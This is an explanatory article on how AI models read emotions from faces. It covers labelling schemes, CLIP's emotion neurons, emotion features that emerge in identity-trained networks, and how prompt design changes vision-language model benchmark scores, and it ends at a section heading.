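# Reading Emotions from Faces with General-Purpose AI Models

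## What reading emotion from a face involves

Facial emotion recognition uses software to label a picture or video of a face with an emotion word, such as "anger" or "sadness". For example, if a job applicant frowns during a recorded video interview, a program might report "anger" to the recruiter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) reports that some companies were already testing software to track applicants' facial movements in interviews.

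The word "anger" covers three steps. First, the program has to detect that the applicant's eyebrows came down and drew together. Second, it has to give that movement the name that people watching the video would give it, and many of them might well say that the applicant looks angry. Third, the recruiter will probably take the report to mean that the applicant *is* angry, which is a claim about a state of mind. Each step can be wrong even when the one before it is right. For example, the eyebrows may have moved and every viewer may agree that the face looks angry, but the applicant may only be trying to hear a question over a bad connection.

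A facial expression is the visible movement or arrangement of the face, whatever caused it. The perceived emotion is the one observers say the face shows. The felt emotion is the person's actual emotional state, and psychologists dispute how much a face reveals about it.

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) uses "facial expression recognition" only for work on what a face displays. It uses "facial affect recognition" for the wider attempt to infer something nobody can observe directly, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. The distinction depends on what the developers are trying to infer. Both kinds of program can output "anger", so a recruiter cannot tell from the output which kind is running.

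In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call the step from face to feeling a reverse inference, an inference from a visible effect back to a hidden cause. They write it as a conditional probability, p(anger | scowl), the probability that a person is angry given that the person scowls. (They use "scowl" for lowered brows and "frown" for the face that people associate with sadness.) p(anger | scowl) is easy to confuse with p(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls, but the two can differ greatly.

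A scowl can be weak evidence of anger even if angry people often scowl. Suppose, as an invented example, that applicants are angry in 20 of every 1,000 moments of interview and scowl in half of those. Suppose they also scowl in a tenth of the other 980 moments, because they are concentrating or puzzled. Only 10 of the 108 scowls, or about 9%, would then come from anger. That percentage depends on how common anger is in interviews and how often people scowl for other reasons, and the video doesn't show either.

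### Categories, scales and action units

Most systems answer with one of the six basic emotion categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen did most to make this list standard. Datasets often extend it. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of short video clips. DFEW adds "neutral" to the six, and MAFW has eleven categories, including contempt, anxiety, helplessness and disappointment. If the list doesn't include concentration, a program that must choose from it will give the applicant's concentrating face some other label.

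Other systems return numbers for valence, which is how positive or negative something is, and arousal, which is how exciting or agitating it is as opposed to calm. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017), a large collection of labelled faces, puts both on scales from −1 to +1, so each face becomes a point on a plane. Its labelling program warned annotators if they rated a happy face outside the expected range, a valence above 0 and an arousal between −0.2 and 0.5. Unlike a category alone, the scales can record that one smile looks stronger than another. But the ratings still describe how an annotator perceived the face and don't measure what the person felt.

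The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978, breaks facial movement down into numbered action units, each linked to a muscle or group of muscles and visible on the face. Unit 1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, unit 4 lowers the brows, and unit 15 pulls down the corners of the lips. Human coders train for weeks, then go through video frame by frame and list the movements they see. FACS does not specify whether those movements express an emotion or anything else.

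A recipe combines units from the list to identify an emotion. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026) gives the usual recipe for sadness as 1 + 4 + 15, meaning the inner brows go up, the brows also draw down and together, and the mouth corners drop. Recipes vary from author to author. Some that Barrett and colleagues collect add unit 17, which raises the chin. A pattern from a 2018 cross-cultural study has lowered brows, closed eyes and a lowered head, but no mouth movement.

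The applicant's lowered brow, unit 4, turns up in a good many recipes. These five come from a single published set that Barrett and colleagues reproduce:

| Proposed state | Action units | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 17, 23, 24 | Furrowed brows, wide eyes, lips tight and pressed together |
| Confusion | 4, 7, 56 | Furrowed brows, narrowed eyelids, tilted head |
| Fear | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 20, 25 | Brows up and drawn together, tense lower lids, stretched and parted lips |
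| Pain | 4, 6, 7, 9, 17, 18, 23, 24 | Furrowed brows, eyes shut tight, wrinkled nose, pressed lips |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 6, 15, 17 | Knitted brows, mouth corners down, lower lip up |

A program that picks up unit 4 and little else has a movement that fits all five.

Commercial software both detects action units and converts them into emotion readings. Version 8 of FaceReader, a widely used product, detects 20 of the 46 action units, according to Shepelenko and colleagues, and converts them into the six categories, a neutral state, valence and arousal. Other products detect a different subset. Glasses, beards or anything else on the face can hide a unit. Some researchers first record the person's neutral face, or the moments before the event of interest, and adjust the readings for it, because a person whose brows sit low at rest might otherwise seem to be scowling.

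Researchers also distinguish posed expressions, which people make on request, from spontaneous ones. Early collections of faces were mostly posed, with volunteers portraying each emotion in a well-lit laboratory. Later teams tried to capture real reactions. One team filmed 27 people as they watched a four-minute video, and another team asked participants to find something in a black box, then set off a loud noise. Mollahosseini and colleagues cite studies in which posed and spontaneous expressions differed in shape, strength and timing. A posed face is also labeled with the emotion the researcher requested, which the volunteer may not have felt.

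### How developers build an emotion classifier

AffectNet is a good example of a program built only to sort faces by emotion. To collect images, Mollahosseini and colleagues wrote search phrases such as "furious young lady" and "astonished senior", had native speakers produce equivalents in five more languages, and ran 1,250 queries through Google, Bing and Yahoo. They left out stock-photo sites, where people pose unnaturally. They then ran face-detection software on the results and kept more than a million images with at least one face.

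The team hired and trained twelve annotators at the University of Denver to label 450,000 of the images. For each face, the annotator picked one of eight expressions (the basic six, neutral and contempt) and clicked a point to rate valence and arousal. Annotators could also choose "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". "None" included faces that looked bored, confused, ashamed or focused, so the applicant straining to hear the question might have been labeled "none". Most images had only one annotator because time and money were limited. Two annotators independently labeled 36,000 of the images without knowing the search phrase used to find each one.

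The rest is arithmetic. A neural network takes in the pixels and returns a score for each category. The training procedure compares those scores with the annotator's label and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to shrink the mismatch, and repeats this over the whole collection. Shou, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*, give the general goal of such training, which in simplified form is:

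θ* = arg min E[ L( f(x; θ), y ) ]

Here x is the image, y is its label, and f(x; θ) is the network's output when its parameters are θ. L is the penalty for a mismatch between output and label, and E is the average over the data. Training searches for the θ with the lowest average penalty. In AffectNet, y is the label the annotator chose. The formula does not include what the person in the photograph felt. The pictures came from a search engine, so the annotators could not ask the people in them.

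### How a general model does the job from an instruction

A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. A vision-language model (VLM) handles images and text together, and either matches the two or answers in text. People can use a VLM for emotion recognition even if its developers did not build it for that task.

CLIP is the best-known matching model. *Text-guided Weakly Supervised Framework for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) reports that CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, and that a similar model, ALIGN, had 1.8 billion. This training places images and texts as points in a shared space, with each image close to the text that belongs with it and far from texts that do not. *LaCoVL-FER* (2026) credits this shared space for the models' usefulness on new tasks. To label a face, a user writes candidate sentences,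 such as "a photo of an angry person" and "a photo of a sad person", and the model turns the sentences and the photo into points. The user then picks the sentence nearest to the photo. This is called zero-shot use because the model performs the task from an instruction alone, without examples or task-specific training.

Newer VLMs write their answers as text. In the design Shou and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Pandey and colleagues used two general models of this kind, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. They took sixteen evenly spaced frames from each clip, left out the sound and any captions, and had the models choose an emotion. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL by training it further on labelled clips, which makes a general model somewhat more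 like a purpose-built one.

Where the law permits it, a recruiter could try this zero-shot with a one-sentence prompt (the European Union bans some such uses at work and in schools). The wording determines which kind of emotion the prompt is about. "Which emotion does this face appear to show?" asks about perceived emotion, while "How does this applicant feel?" asks about felt emotion. Given the same image, the model may well return the same word for both.

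General models can do without hired annotators, but they still learn their emotion words from people, who wrote the text paired with each training picture. The writer was presumably often an onlooker and sometimes the person in the picture, and the procedure that matches pictures to text does not distinguish between the two.

### What "accuracy" is measured against

Researchers score these programs by comparing their answers with reference labels, the human answers that count as correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that match, so what it measures depends on what the labels represent.

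In DFEW, ten people vote on the emotion in each clip and the majority vote is treated as the correct answer, although what the person in the clip felt remains unknown. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a clip that six annotators call neutral and four call sad. A model that answers "sad" is marked just as wrong as one that answers "angry", which none of the ten chose.

Two annotators labeled each test image in AffectNet. If they disagreed and one had picked the emotion in the search phrase used to find the image, that emotion became the reference label, which counts as the correct answer. In the remaining disagreements, the dataset's creators chose one of the two labels at random.

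If seven out of ten observers say the applicant looks angry, "anger" is the correct answer on the test, even if the applicant was in fact concentrating. A program that detected the concentration and reported it would be marked wrong. A perfect score therefore means perfect agreement with observers. How well it reflects what people feel depends on how often observers are right about feelings, which the test cannot measure. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers often call this agreement "accuracy" anyway.

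Other reference labels are possible. Movements are usually labelled by expert FACS coders, who can also make mistakes. Electrodes on the skin can also record the electrical activity of the facial muscles without a human judge. Felt emotion is most often labelled by asking the person, as a few collections do. The 32 participants in DEAP rated the valence and arousal of music videos they watched, and the 46 in RECOLA reported their own valence and arousal before and after a joint task.

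Shepelenko and colleagues compared several of these measures. They showed 88 people pictures of dogs, invited them to donate money, and collected FaceReader's output and the participants' ratings of their own emotions. They also recorded muscle activity in 43 of the participants. This kind of design can test a program against something other than an onlooker's opinion. But self-ratings still depend on what people can and will report. Some people cannot put their emotional state into words, and a job applicant has good reason not to admit to anger.

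## Emotion features in networks trained for other tasks

A general-purpose model can name the emotion on a face although nobody built it to detect emotions. Researchers call this an emergent ability because the model's training did not set that task as a goal. Such abilities are easiest to study in a network trained for one narrow task. Between 2021 and 2023, three research teams searched networks trained only to tell people apart for information about facial expressions. These networks are outdated and far smaller than current VLMs, but the researchers knew what kind of labels each one had learned from, which outsiders can rarely establish for a current model.

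An identification network has to give a person the same name whether they scowl or smile, so one might expect training to remove information about expression.

### Expression units in VGG-Face

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, examined VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million photographs to recognize 2,622 people. An image passes through thirteen convolutional layers, in which each unit computes one number, its activation, from a small patch of the layer before. Three further layers use the result to identify the person. Zhou and colleagues studied the 100,352 units in the last convolutional layer.

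They fed in 624 laboratory photographs of 104 people, each posing the six basic emotions. For every unit they ran an analysis of variance, a test of whether average activations differ between groups by more than random scatter would explain. They kept a unit if its activation differed between expressions (p ≤ 0.01) but did not detectably differ between people (p > 0.01). That left 1,259 units, or 1.25% of the layer. To find out which expression each unit preferred, they calculated a tuning value:

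tuning value = (mean activation for one expression − mean activation for all images) / standard deviation across all images

Almost every one of the 1,259 units responded selectively to a single expression.

The number of selected units is weak evidence by itself. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1% of units would pass by chance, or around 1,000 in a layer of this size, although the identity condition would remove some of them. A better test is whether the selected units carry information about faces that were not used to select them.

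Zhou and colleagues tested this with a support vector classifier, a standard method that learns boundaries between groups of points. They trained it on the units' activations, in compressed form, and the correct expression labels. On held-out portions of the original 624 photographs, it was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. That figure overstates its accuracy because the team had used the same photographs to pick the units. The same classifier then labeled 402 photographs of 67 other people from the Radboud Faces Database, also posed in a laboratory, and got 67.9% right, compared with 73.5% for twenty college students.

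Everyday photographs were much harder. On 4,800 web images of faces from AffectNet, the classifier matched the annotators' label 29.6% of the time. Even a group of 36 students, who had to choose one of six emotions, agreed with the annotators only 46.8% of the time.

The network and the students also made similar mistakes. There are 30 ways to mistake one of six expressions for another, such as calling fear surprise. The researchers ranked these errors by frequency for the network and for the students, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.48 on the Radboud photographs and 0.27 on AffectNet. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.48 means that the two rankings put the same error higher in about three out of four pairs of errors. Both the network and the students mixed up fear and surprise, and both often mistook disgust for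 anger and anger for sadness.

Zhou and colleagues question their own result because any method that compares pictures might confuse fear and surprise, which both involve wide eyes and an open mouth. Earlier researchers had found human-like errors even with a simple statistical analysis of pixels and shapes. The team therefore tried a test from human psychology, in which one expression gradually turns into another.

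When a photograph of a happy face changes gradually into one of the same person looking angry, people tend to see happiness for a while and then switch rather abruptly to seeing anger, an effect called categorical perception. The researchers trained a classifier on the two unblended expressions, using only units that responded most strongly to happiness or anger, and had it label blends that went from one to the other in 201 small steps. The share of "anger" answers followed an S-shaped curve, staying low, climbing steeply in the middle and then leveling off. If the units merely tracked the physical change, the share should have risen in a straight line. All seven pairs of expressions they tested gave an S-shaped curve.

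A classifier with only two possible answers might produce some of that S shape by itself, so the comparison with other networks is more informative than the curve alone.

### The object-trained and untrained controls

Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure on two networks with nearly the same architecture. One was VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and the other was an untrained VGG-Face with random weights. Both had "expression-selective" units by the same statistical test.

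| Network | What it learned to recognize | Expression-selective units | Accuracy on AffectNet | Similarity of errors to people's (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 2,622 people | 1,259 | 29.6% | 0.27 |
| VGG-16 | 1,000 kinds of object | 835 | 23.3% | −0.002 |
| Untrained VGG-Face | Nothing | 644 | 21.6% | 0.02 |

All three networks performed better than chance, so finding such units in a network does not show that it learned anything about faces. But only VGG-Face made human-like errors. The other two gave straighter curves on the blended faces, with a weak S shape for very few pairs.

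The researchers also turned the AffectNet faces upside down, which keeps every texture and edge but changes their arrangement. Accuracy fell to near chance for all three networks, as it did when the researchers scrambled the faces or reversed light and dark. Simple image properties such as brightness therefore can't explain much of the result.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that human-like perception of expressions depends on experience with recognizing faces. Their controls support a slightly weaker claim, because VGG-Face differed from VGG-16 in both its training images and its training task. The study did not include a network trained on faces for another purpose, such as estimating age, which would have helped separate the effects of the two.

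### Why identity training keeps expression information

A year earlier, Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021) had found expression information in a different network without selecting particular units (*Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*). Their network had learned to identify faces from 5.7 million images and represented each face as 512 numbers. They gave it 4,060 photographs of 58 actors showing seven expressions (the six basic emotions and neutral), taken from five angles.

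When the researchers plotted the summaries, the photographs grouped by person, then by viewing angle, and then loosely by expression. The researchers trained simple classifiers on all but one of the actors and tested them on the remaining one. The classifiers recognized happiness 76.8% of the time and fear 42.0%, compared with about 14.3% for guessing. The happiness figure matches Zhou's by coincidence. Accuracy hardly changed with the viewing angle. People also tend to find happiness easiest to recognize and fear hardest, though they are more accurate overall.

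Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, trained their own networks from scratch, which let them follow the information through the layers. One network learned to identify 1,503 people from 28,709 small grayscale pictures. The team then froze its weights and added a readout layer, a simple classifier that learns to predict expression labels from the network's activations. They trained the readout on laboratory photographs taken from two angles and tested it on photographs from a third.

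The readout's accuracy at identifying expressions rose from 17.6% with activations from an early part of the network to 44.4% with activations from the last part. Accuracy at identifying the person also rose, from 9.6% to 53.8%. If the network were discarding information about expressions in order to identify people, accuracy on expressions should have fallen.

A readout working directly from pixels scored 20.4%, and one attached to an untrained network scored 16.5%. A network of the same design trained to recognize expressions reached 53.4%. Surprisingly, a network trained only to classify land images, with no faces in its training data, reached 33.0%. Much of what a readout needs to tell expressions apart seems to come from general visual training. Training on identity added about 11 percentage points to that 33.0%.

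Schwartz and colleagues argue that an identification network retains information about expressions because it has to separate the effects of identity and expression on a picture to get the name right. A raised cheek could belong to a person with high cheekbones or to a person who is smiling. A network that can distinguish the changes caused by a smile is less likely to misidentify the person.

Suppose a network summarizes each face in two numbers. Anna's neutral face is (2, 0) and her smiling face is (2, 1), while Ben's are (5, 0) and (5, 1). The first number is enough to identify the person, and the second doesn't interfere. Training that rewards only correct names therefore doesn't push the network to remove the second number, and a readout added later can use it to detect smiles.

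In this example, identity and expression lie in perpendicular directions. Schwartz and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in real networks. They took the five directions in which activations varied most between people and the five in which they varied most between expressions, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap shrank from layer to layer, as the explanation predicts, although some remained. The overlap was larger in the network trained on land images.

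Colón and colleagues suggest another reason, which could be true at the same time. An expression may help identify someone, because some people have a distinctive smile. Facial movement can also exaggerate features that are less obvious at rest.

All three studies relied on a classifier trained on expression labels. VGG-Face can only return a person's name, not an emotion such as "anger". Its identity training produced information that could be used to build a separate emotion classifier. Most of the test photographs showed posed rather than spontaneous expressions.

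### How CLIP chooses a label

OpenAI's CLIP can produce the label itself because its training includes language. It has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the input's position in a space shared by images and texts.

Training adjusts both networks so that the embeddings of a photograph and its own caption become more similar, while those of mismatched pairs become less similar. A set of 1,000 captioned photographs gives a million possible pairs, of which only 1,000 are correct. Detecting the brother's expression helps the networks match a photograph to "my grumpy brother at breakfast" rather than "my cheerful brother at breakfast".

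The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Say the applicant's photograph has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. The user offers three sentences:

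| Sentence | Embedding | Cosine with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an angry person" | (4, 3) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| "a photo of a sad person" | (0, 5) | 20 / 25 = 0.80 |
| "a photo of a happy person" | (4, −3) | 0 / 25 = 0.00 |

The label is "angry". The user then adds "a photo of a person concentrating", with the embedding (5, 12). Its cosine with the photograph's embedding is 63 / 65, or about 0.97, so the label changes to "concentrating" although the photograph is the same. CLIP's zero-shot answer is always the best match on the user's list, even if the list is poor.

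The user also decides how to word the sentences. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Facial Expression Recognition by LLM Knowledge Transfer (Appendix)*, tried CLIP with three wordings: the emotion word alone, "an expression of [emotion]", and "a photo of a face with an expression of [emotion]". They also tried combining several prompts.

OpenAI's researchers also had to choose the wording of their prompts when they tested CLIP on FER2013, a set of small grayscale faces with seven expression labels. They used more than one name for some of the emotions, according to *Prompts for Image Classification*, a copy of their prompt list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. CLIP needed no labeled faces for the test, but the researchers still adapted the prompts to the dataset.

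A later model card on Hugging Face gives results for a large CLIP model on FER2013. As released, the model matched 50.0% of the reference labels. Guessing would match about 14%, so CLIP had evidently learned a lot about expressions from captions. Further training of its image network on labeled examples from FER2013 raised the figure to 75.9%. Schwartz and colleagues cite a human accuracy of 65% on this dataset, and their own small expression network reached 63.5%. Some of CLIP's 26-point gain may reflect the habits of FER2013's labelers more than any improvement in reading faces.

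### Emotion neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual units, or neurons, in CLIP's image network. They looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and used feature visualization, in which software gradually adjusts an artificial image to activate a chosen neuron as much as possible.

Goh and colleagues found dozens of neurons that each responded to an emotion. One responded to smiles and also to pictures of words like "joy". Another responded to surprise even when something covered most of the face, and to written slang such as "OMG!". Emotion neurons also reacted to drawings, body language and animals. Goh and colleagues think the neurons develop because a small change in expression can alter the whole meaning of a picture, and therefore its likely caption.

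CLIP's emotion neurons are broader than the expression units in VGG-Face. Zhou and colleagues selected the VGG-Face units by their response to faces with different expressions, while a CLIP neuron for happiness can respond without any face in the picture. If the applicant sat in front of a poster with the word "joy" on it, the poster could contribute to a "happy" label. In tests with objects, Goh and colleagues changed CLIP's answer for a photograph of a chihuahua to "pizza" by overlaying that word on the image.

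CLIP has fewer emotion neurons than English has emotion words. To find out how it represents the other emotions, the researchers took sentences such as "I feel bored" and calculated which image neurons would increase CLIP's match score for each one. "Bored" was roughly a relaxation neuron plus a grumpiness neuron, and "jealous" was a success neuron plus a grumpiness neuron. They checked these combinations by artificially increasing the activation of the top neuron in each while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the neuron and saw the effect.

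They then reduced the whole set of emotion words to two factors, which roughly matched valence and arousal, the scales that psychologists use. With seven factors, they got close to a familiar list of emotions, except that a group related to affection replaced disgust. CLIP learned from English captions, and the researchers probed it with English emotion words, so these patterns could come from how English speakers write about emotions rather than from the structure of human feeling.

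Some of the recipes were troubling. The one for "confident" included a neuron that detects overweight people, and the one for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture. When OpenAI announced the findings in 2021, it warned that such associations would probably remain whether people used CLIP zero-shot or fine-tuned it.

In the announcement, the researchers also described a limit of studying single neurons. CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information was spread across many neurons. The same could be true of an emotion, so the list of emotion neurons may show only some of what CLIP represents.

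Goh and colleagues warned that CLIP's emotion neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, and that the people pictured may be in a different mental state. CLIP may misidentify a cue, or identify it correctly when the cue itself is misleading. The researchers cited a review by Barrett and colleagues as evidence that facial expressions do not reliably reveal what someone feels. A neuron that responds to every scowl would also respond to an applicant who scowls while straining to hear.

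### What "not trained for it" can mean

Developers can truthfully say they did not build a model to recognize emotions, but the training data behind that statement can vary. The data may have contained no information about expressions beyond the pictures themselves. It may also have included emotion words in ordinary captions, or faces deliberately labeled with emotions and mixed in with other material. Any resulting emotion features would need a different explanation in each case.

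The networks in the face-identification studies could not have learned their emotion features from emotion words or emotion labels. Their training labels were identities, so VGG-Face, for example, was not trained on captions that described faces as "sad". Researchers used emotion labels only later, to select units or to train classifiers to read the activations. The evidence is clearest in the study by Schwartz and colleagues, because they trained the networks themselves on a known set of pictures. Identity labels could still have led the networks to detect expressions indirectly. If some celebrities smile in most of their photographs, detecting a smile would help a network identify them.

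CLIP differs in that its training data linked faces to emotion words. A photograph captioned "my sad little brother" is in effect a labeled example. The label is less reliable than a trained annotator's and may describe the situation more than the face, but CLIP had 400 million image-caption pairs to learn from. It is still surprising that CLIP learned so much about emotion from captions written for other reasons.

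CLIP may also have trained on some of the photographs that researchers later used to test it. Its training pairs came from the internet, and expression datasets often consist of pictures from the web, as AffectNet does. The overlap would matter most if the emotion label accompanied the picture, for example in a file name or on a page of samples from the dataset, and much less if the caption was unrelated. Goh and colleagues studied what CLIP's neurons respond to, but neither their method nor the accuracy figures for FER2013 can show whether those responses came from everyday captions or from labeled datasets.

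For newer models, the claim that a network learned about emotion while training for other tasks can be weaker still. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) describes training on a large set of captions that state the emotions on faces. In its comparison tables, the released CLIP models have zero-shot scores from about 18% to 69%, depending on the model, the test and the measure. Researchers would also call a test of a model trained on such captions "zero-shot" if its training had not included the test dataset, even though emotion recognition was plainly one of the things its developers wanted it to learn.

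Most developers of current VLMs do not publish their full training data, so outsiders usually cannot tell how many labeled expressions a model was trained on. A direct test would train the same VLM twice, once on everything and once without emotion words or expression datasets, and then attach the same kind of readout to both. If the second model still separated scowls from smiles, captions that name emotions could not be the explanation, though the model might be unable to name either expression.

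## Can general models name the emotion on a face?

Two research teams reached almost opposite conclusions from the same 2,500 portraits. Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *EmoNet-Face*, tested a range of commercial VLMs and concluded that on average they were not reliably better than random guessing. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, kept the portraits and the human ratings but changed how they asked for an answer and how they read it. On the clearest emotions, all eleven of the fairly small VLMs they tested agreed with a psychology expert better than a second expert did.

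### The portraits and the experts' ratings

Schuhmann's team made all the faces in the benchmark, EmoNet-Face-HQ, with the image generators Midjourney and Flux. They wrote a description for each image, such as a close-up of a 70-year-old Hispanic or Latino woman who "seems to experience triumph". To get a list of emotions, they had GPT-4 extract emotion nouns from the *Handbook of Emotions*, then worked with psychologists to group 170 terms into 40 categories. The list includes states that the basic six leave out, such as embarrassment, doubt, fatigue and concentration.

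The team hired thirteen annotators with psychology degrees. Four of them rated each portrait on all 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). These ratings can only describe perceived emotion, because the people in the portraits don't exist and have no felt emotion.

Both teams measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, written κ_w. It compares the actual disagreement between two raters with the disagreement to expect if one rater's scores were matched to portraits at random:

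κ_w = 1 − (actual average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose one expert rates anger in four portraits as 0, 0, 2 and 6, and another gives 0, 0, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 0, 4 and 4, which average 2. Pairing each of the first expert's ratings with each of the second's gives sixteen pairs, with an average squared difference of 10. So κ_w is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If the second expert had given the same four ratings in the order 4, 0, 0, 4, the first average would be 6 and κ_w would drop to 0.4. Identical ratings score 1, and a rater who gives every portrait the same number scores 0.

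Across all 40 emotions, pairs of experts averaged only 0.20. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which seems to overstate it. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each emotion, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. It was 0.58 for elation but −0.02 for concentration, so if one of these portraits had shown the job applicant straining to hear a question, we couldn't rely on the experts to agree that the face showed concentration.

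Schuhmann's team also trained their own model, EmpathicInsight-Face, on other generated faces. Its agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. The VLMs did much worse, which suggested that the task needed a purpose-built model.

### A prompt that demands 25 emotions

In the zero-shot prompt, the team asked the model for a written list of emotions and ratings, such as "Anger: 6, Disgust: 2". They told it to list exactly 25 emotions and leave out any it would rate 0. If a reply had the wrong number of entries, the software discarded it and sent the prompt again, up to 20 times. Emotions missing from the final list counted as 0.

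The prompt requires 25 emotions for every face, whatever its expression, while the experts saw about eight in a portrait on average. A model that detects three has to make up ratings for another 22, and the scoring then compares those ratings with the experts' zeros.

The benchmark's published results allow a direct check on the effect of the prompt, because Schuhmann's team ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same portraits with both the 25-emotion prompt and a second prompt that gave worked examples and did not fix the number of emotions. Hallmen and colleagues rescored both runs on the five emotions that the experts agreed on most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with the 25-emotion prompt. With the second prompt, it listed about five emotions per portrait and scored 0.432, close to the 0.468 agreement between two experts.

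The fixed count probably doesn't fully explain the jump. A model could fill out its list with ratings of 1 and still give a 6 to the emotion it detected, which should leave some agreement with the experts. The two prompts also differed in their examples and format, and the second required a reason for each rating. Hallmen's team therefore attributes the jump to the prompt as a whole.

The prompt doesn't explain every result either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.000 with the less restrictive prompt, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.527 with the prompt that required 25 emotions. Gemini's lists varied in length from face to face despite this requirement.

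In the published results, four of the ten VLM runs, all by Gemini models, scored between 0.385 and 0.527. The other six scored 0.008 or less, no better than random ratings. Reporting the results "on average" obscured the difference between models that did well and models that produced almost nothing usable.

### One yes-or-no question at a time

For their own test, Hallmen's team chose eleven models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters. The team replaced the written list with 40 separate questions of the form "Does this face express X?"

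Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and combined them:

P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" has 0.6, then P(yes) is 0.25. The most likely written answer is "no" whether P(yes) is 0.25 or 0.01.

A model's written answer can leave out information that its probabilities contain. For one portrait, Gemma 4 listed ten emotions but not elation, which three of the four experts had rated as present. The model's P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than its P(yes) for elation on 84% of the portraits.

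To convert these probabilities into ratings, the researchers ranked the portraits by P(yes) and assigned ratings in the proportions the experts had used. For example, if the experts gave elation a 0 in 80% of cases, the bottom 80% of portraits would get a 0, and a portrait ranked above 84% of the others would get a low positive rating. The researchers calculated the proportions from half of the portraits and applied them to the other half, so a portrait's own expert ratings could not affect its score. They converted the written ratings the same way.

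| Compared with an individual expert | κ_w on the five emotions |
|---|---|
| Eleven VLMs, written lists (average) | 0.425 |
| A second expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven VLMs, P(yes) (average) | 0.553 |
| EmpathicInsight-Face, smaller version | 0.555 |
| Average rating of three other experts | 0.563 |

The score of the smallest model, MiniCPM-V-4.6, rose from 0.288 to 0.542. Three of the eleven models did significantly better than the smaller version of EmpathicInsight-Face, which was trained for the task, and five did significantly worse. This suggests that the task does not require a purpose-built model.

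A VLM can agree with an expert better than a second expert does without being a better judge of faces, because individual experts have quirks. On the portrait that Gemma 4 rated, one expert gave relief a 7 and two others gave it a 0. A rater who always gave the typical opinion would tend to agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other. Averaging three experts' ratings removes some of their quirks, so the average is a fairer comparison. Only one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, significantly beat that average, and six fell significantly short of it.

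Hallmen's team also measured how much each change had helped. On 500 of the portraits, they asked about one emotion at a time but had the model print a rating from 0 to 7. This scored 0.472, which was 0.059 above the written lists for the same portraits. When they used the probabilities of all eight digits to calculate an average rating, the score rose to 0.521, practically the same as the 0.527 from P(yes). About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from reading probabilities.

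A recruiter with an ordinary chatbot could get the first half by asking separate questions, but the second half requires probabilities that a chat window doesn't show. Asking for the whole list repeatedly is no substitute, since averaging sixteen written lists per portrait gave 0.424, about the same as the original written score.

The higher scores depend on some choices by the researchers. Without the conversion to the experts' proportions, the average for P(yes) was 0.415, compared with 0.394 for written lists, and only two models were significantly above the experts' agreement with each other. Because of this conversion, anyone applying the method to a new kind of picture would first need expert ratings for some of those pictures. The researchers also started every answer with "Answer:", because without that prefix three of the models gave almost no probability to either "yes" or "no"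 and would have begun by writing out their reasoning.

The studies also differed in how they handled written replies that software could not read. Hallmen's team left them out, which raised the written scores and, for one model, removed 23% of the portraits. Pandey and colleagues, who tested VLMs on video clips, counted missing answers as errors.

### Where the improvement shrinks

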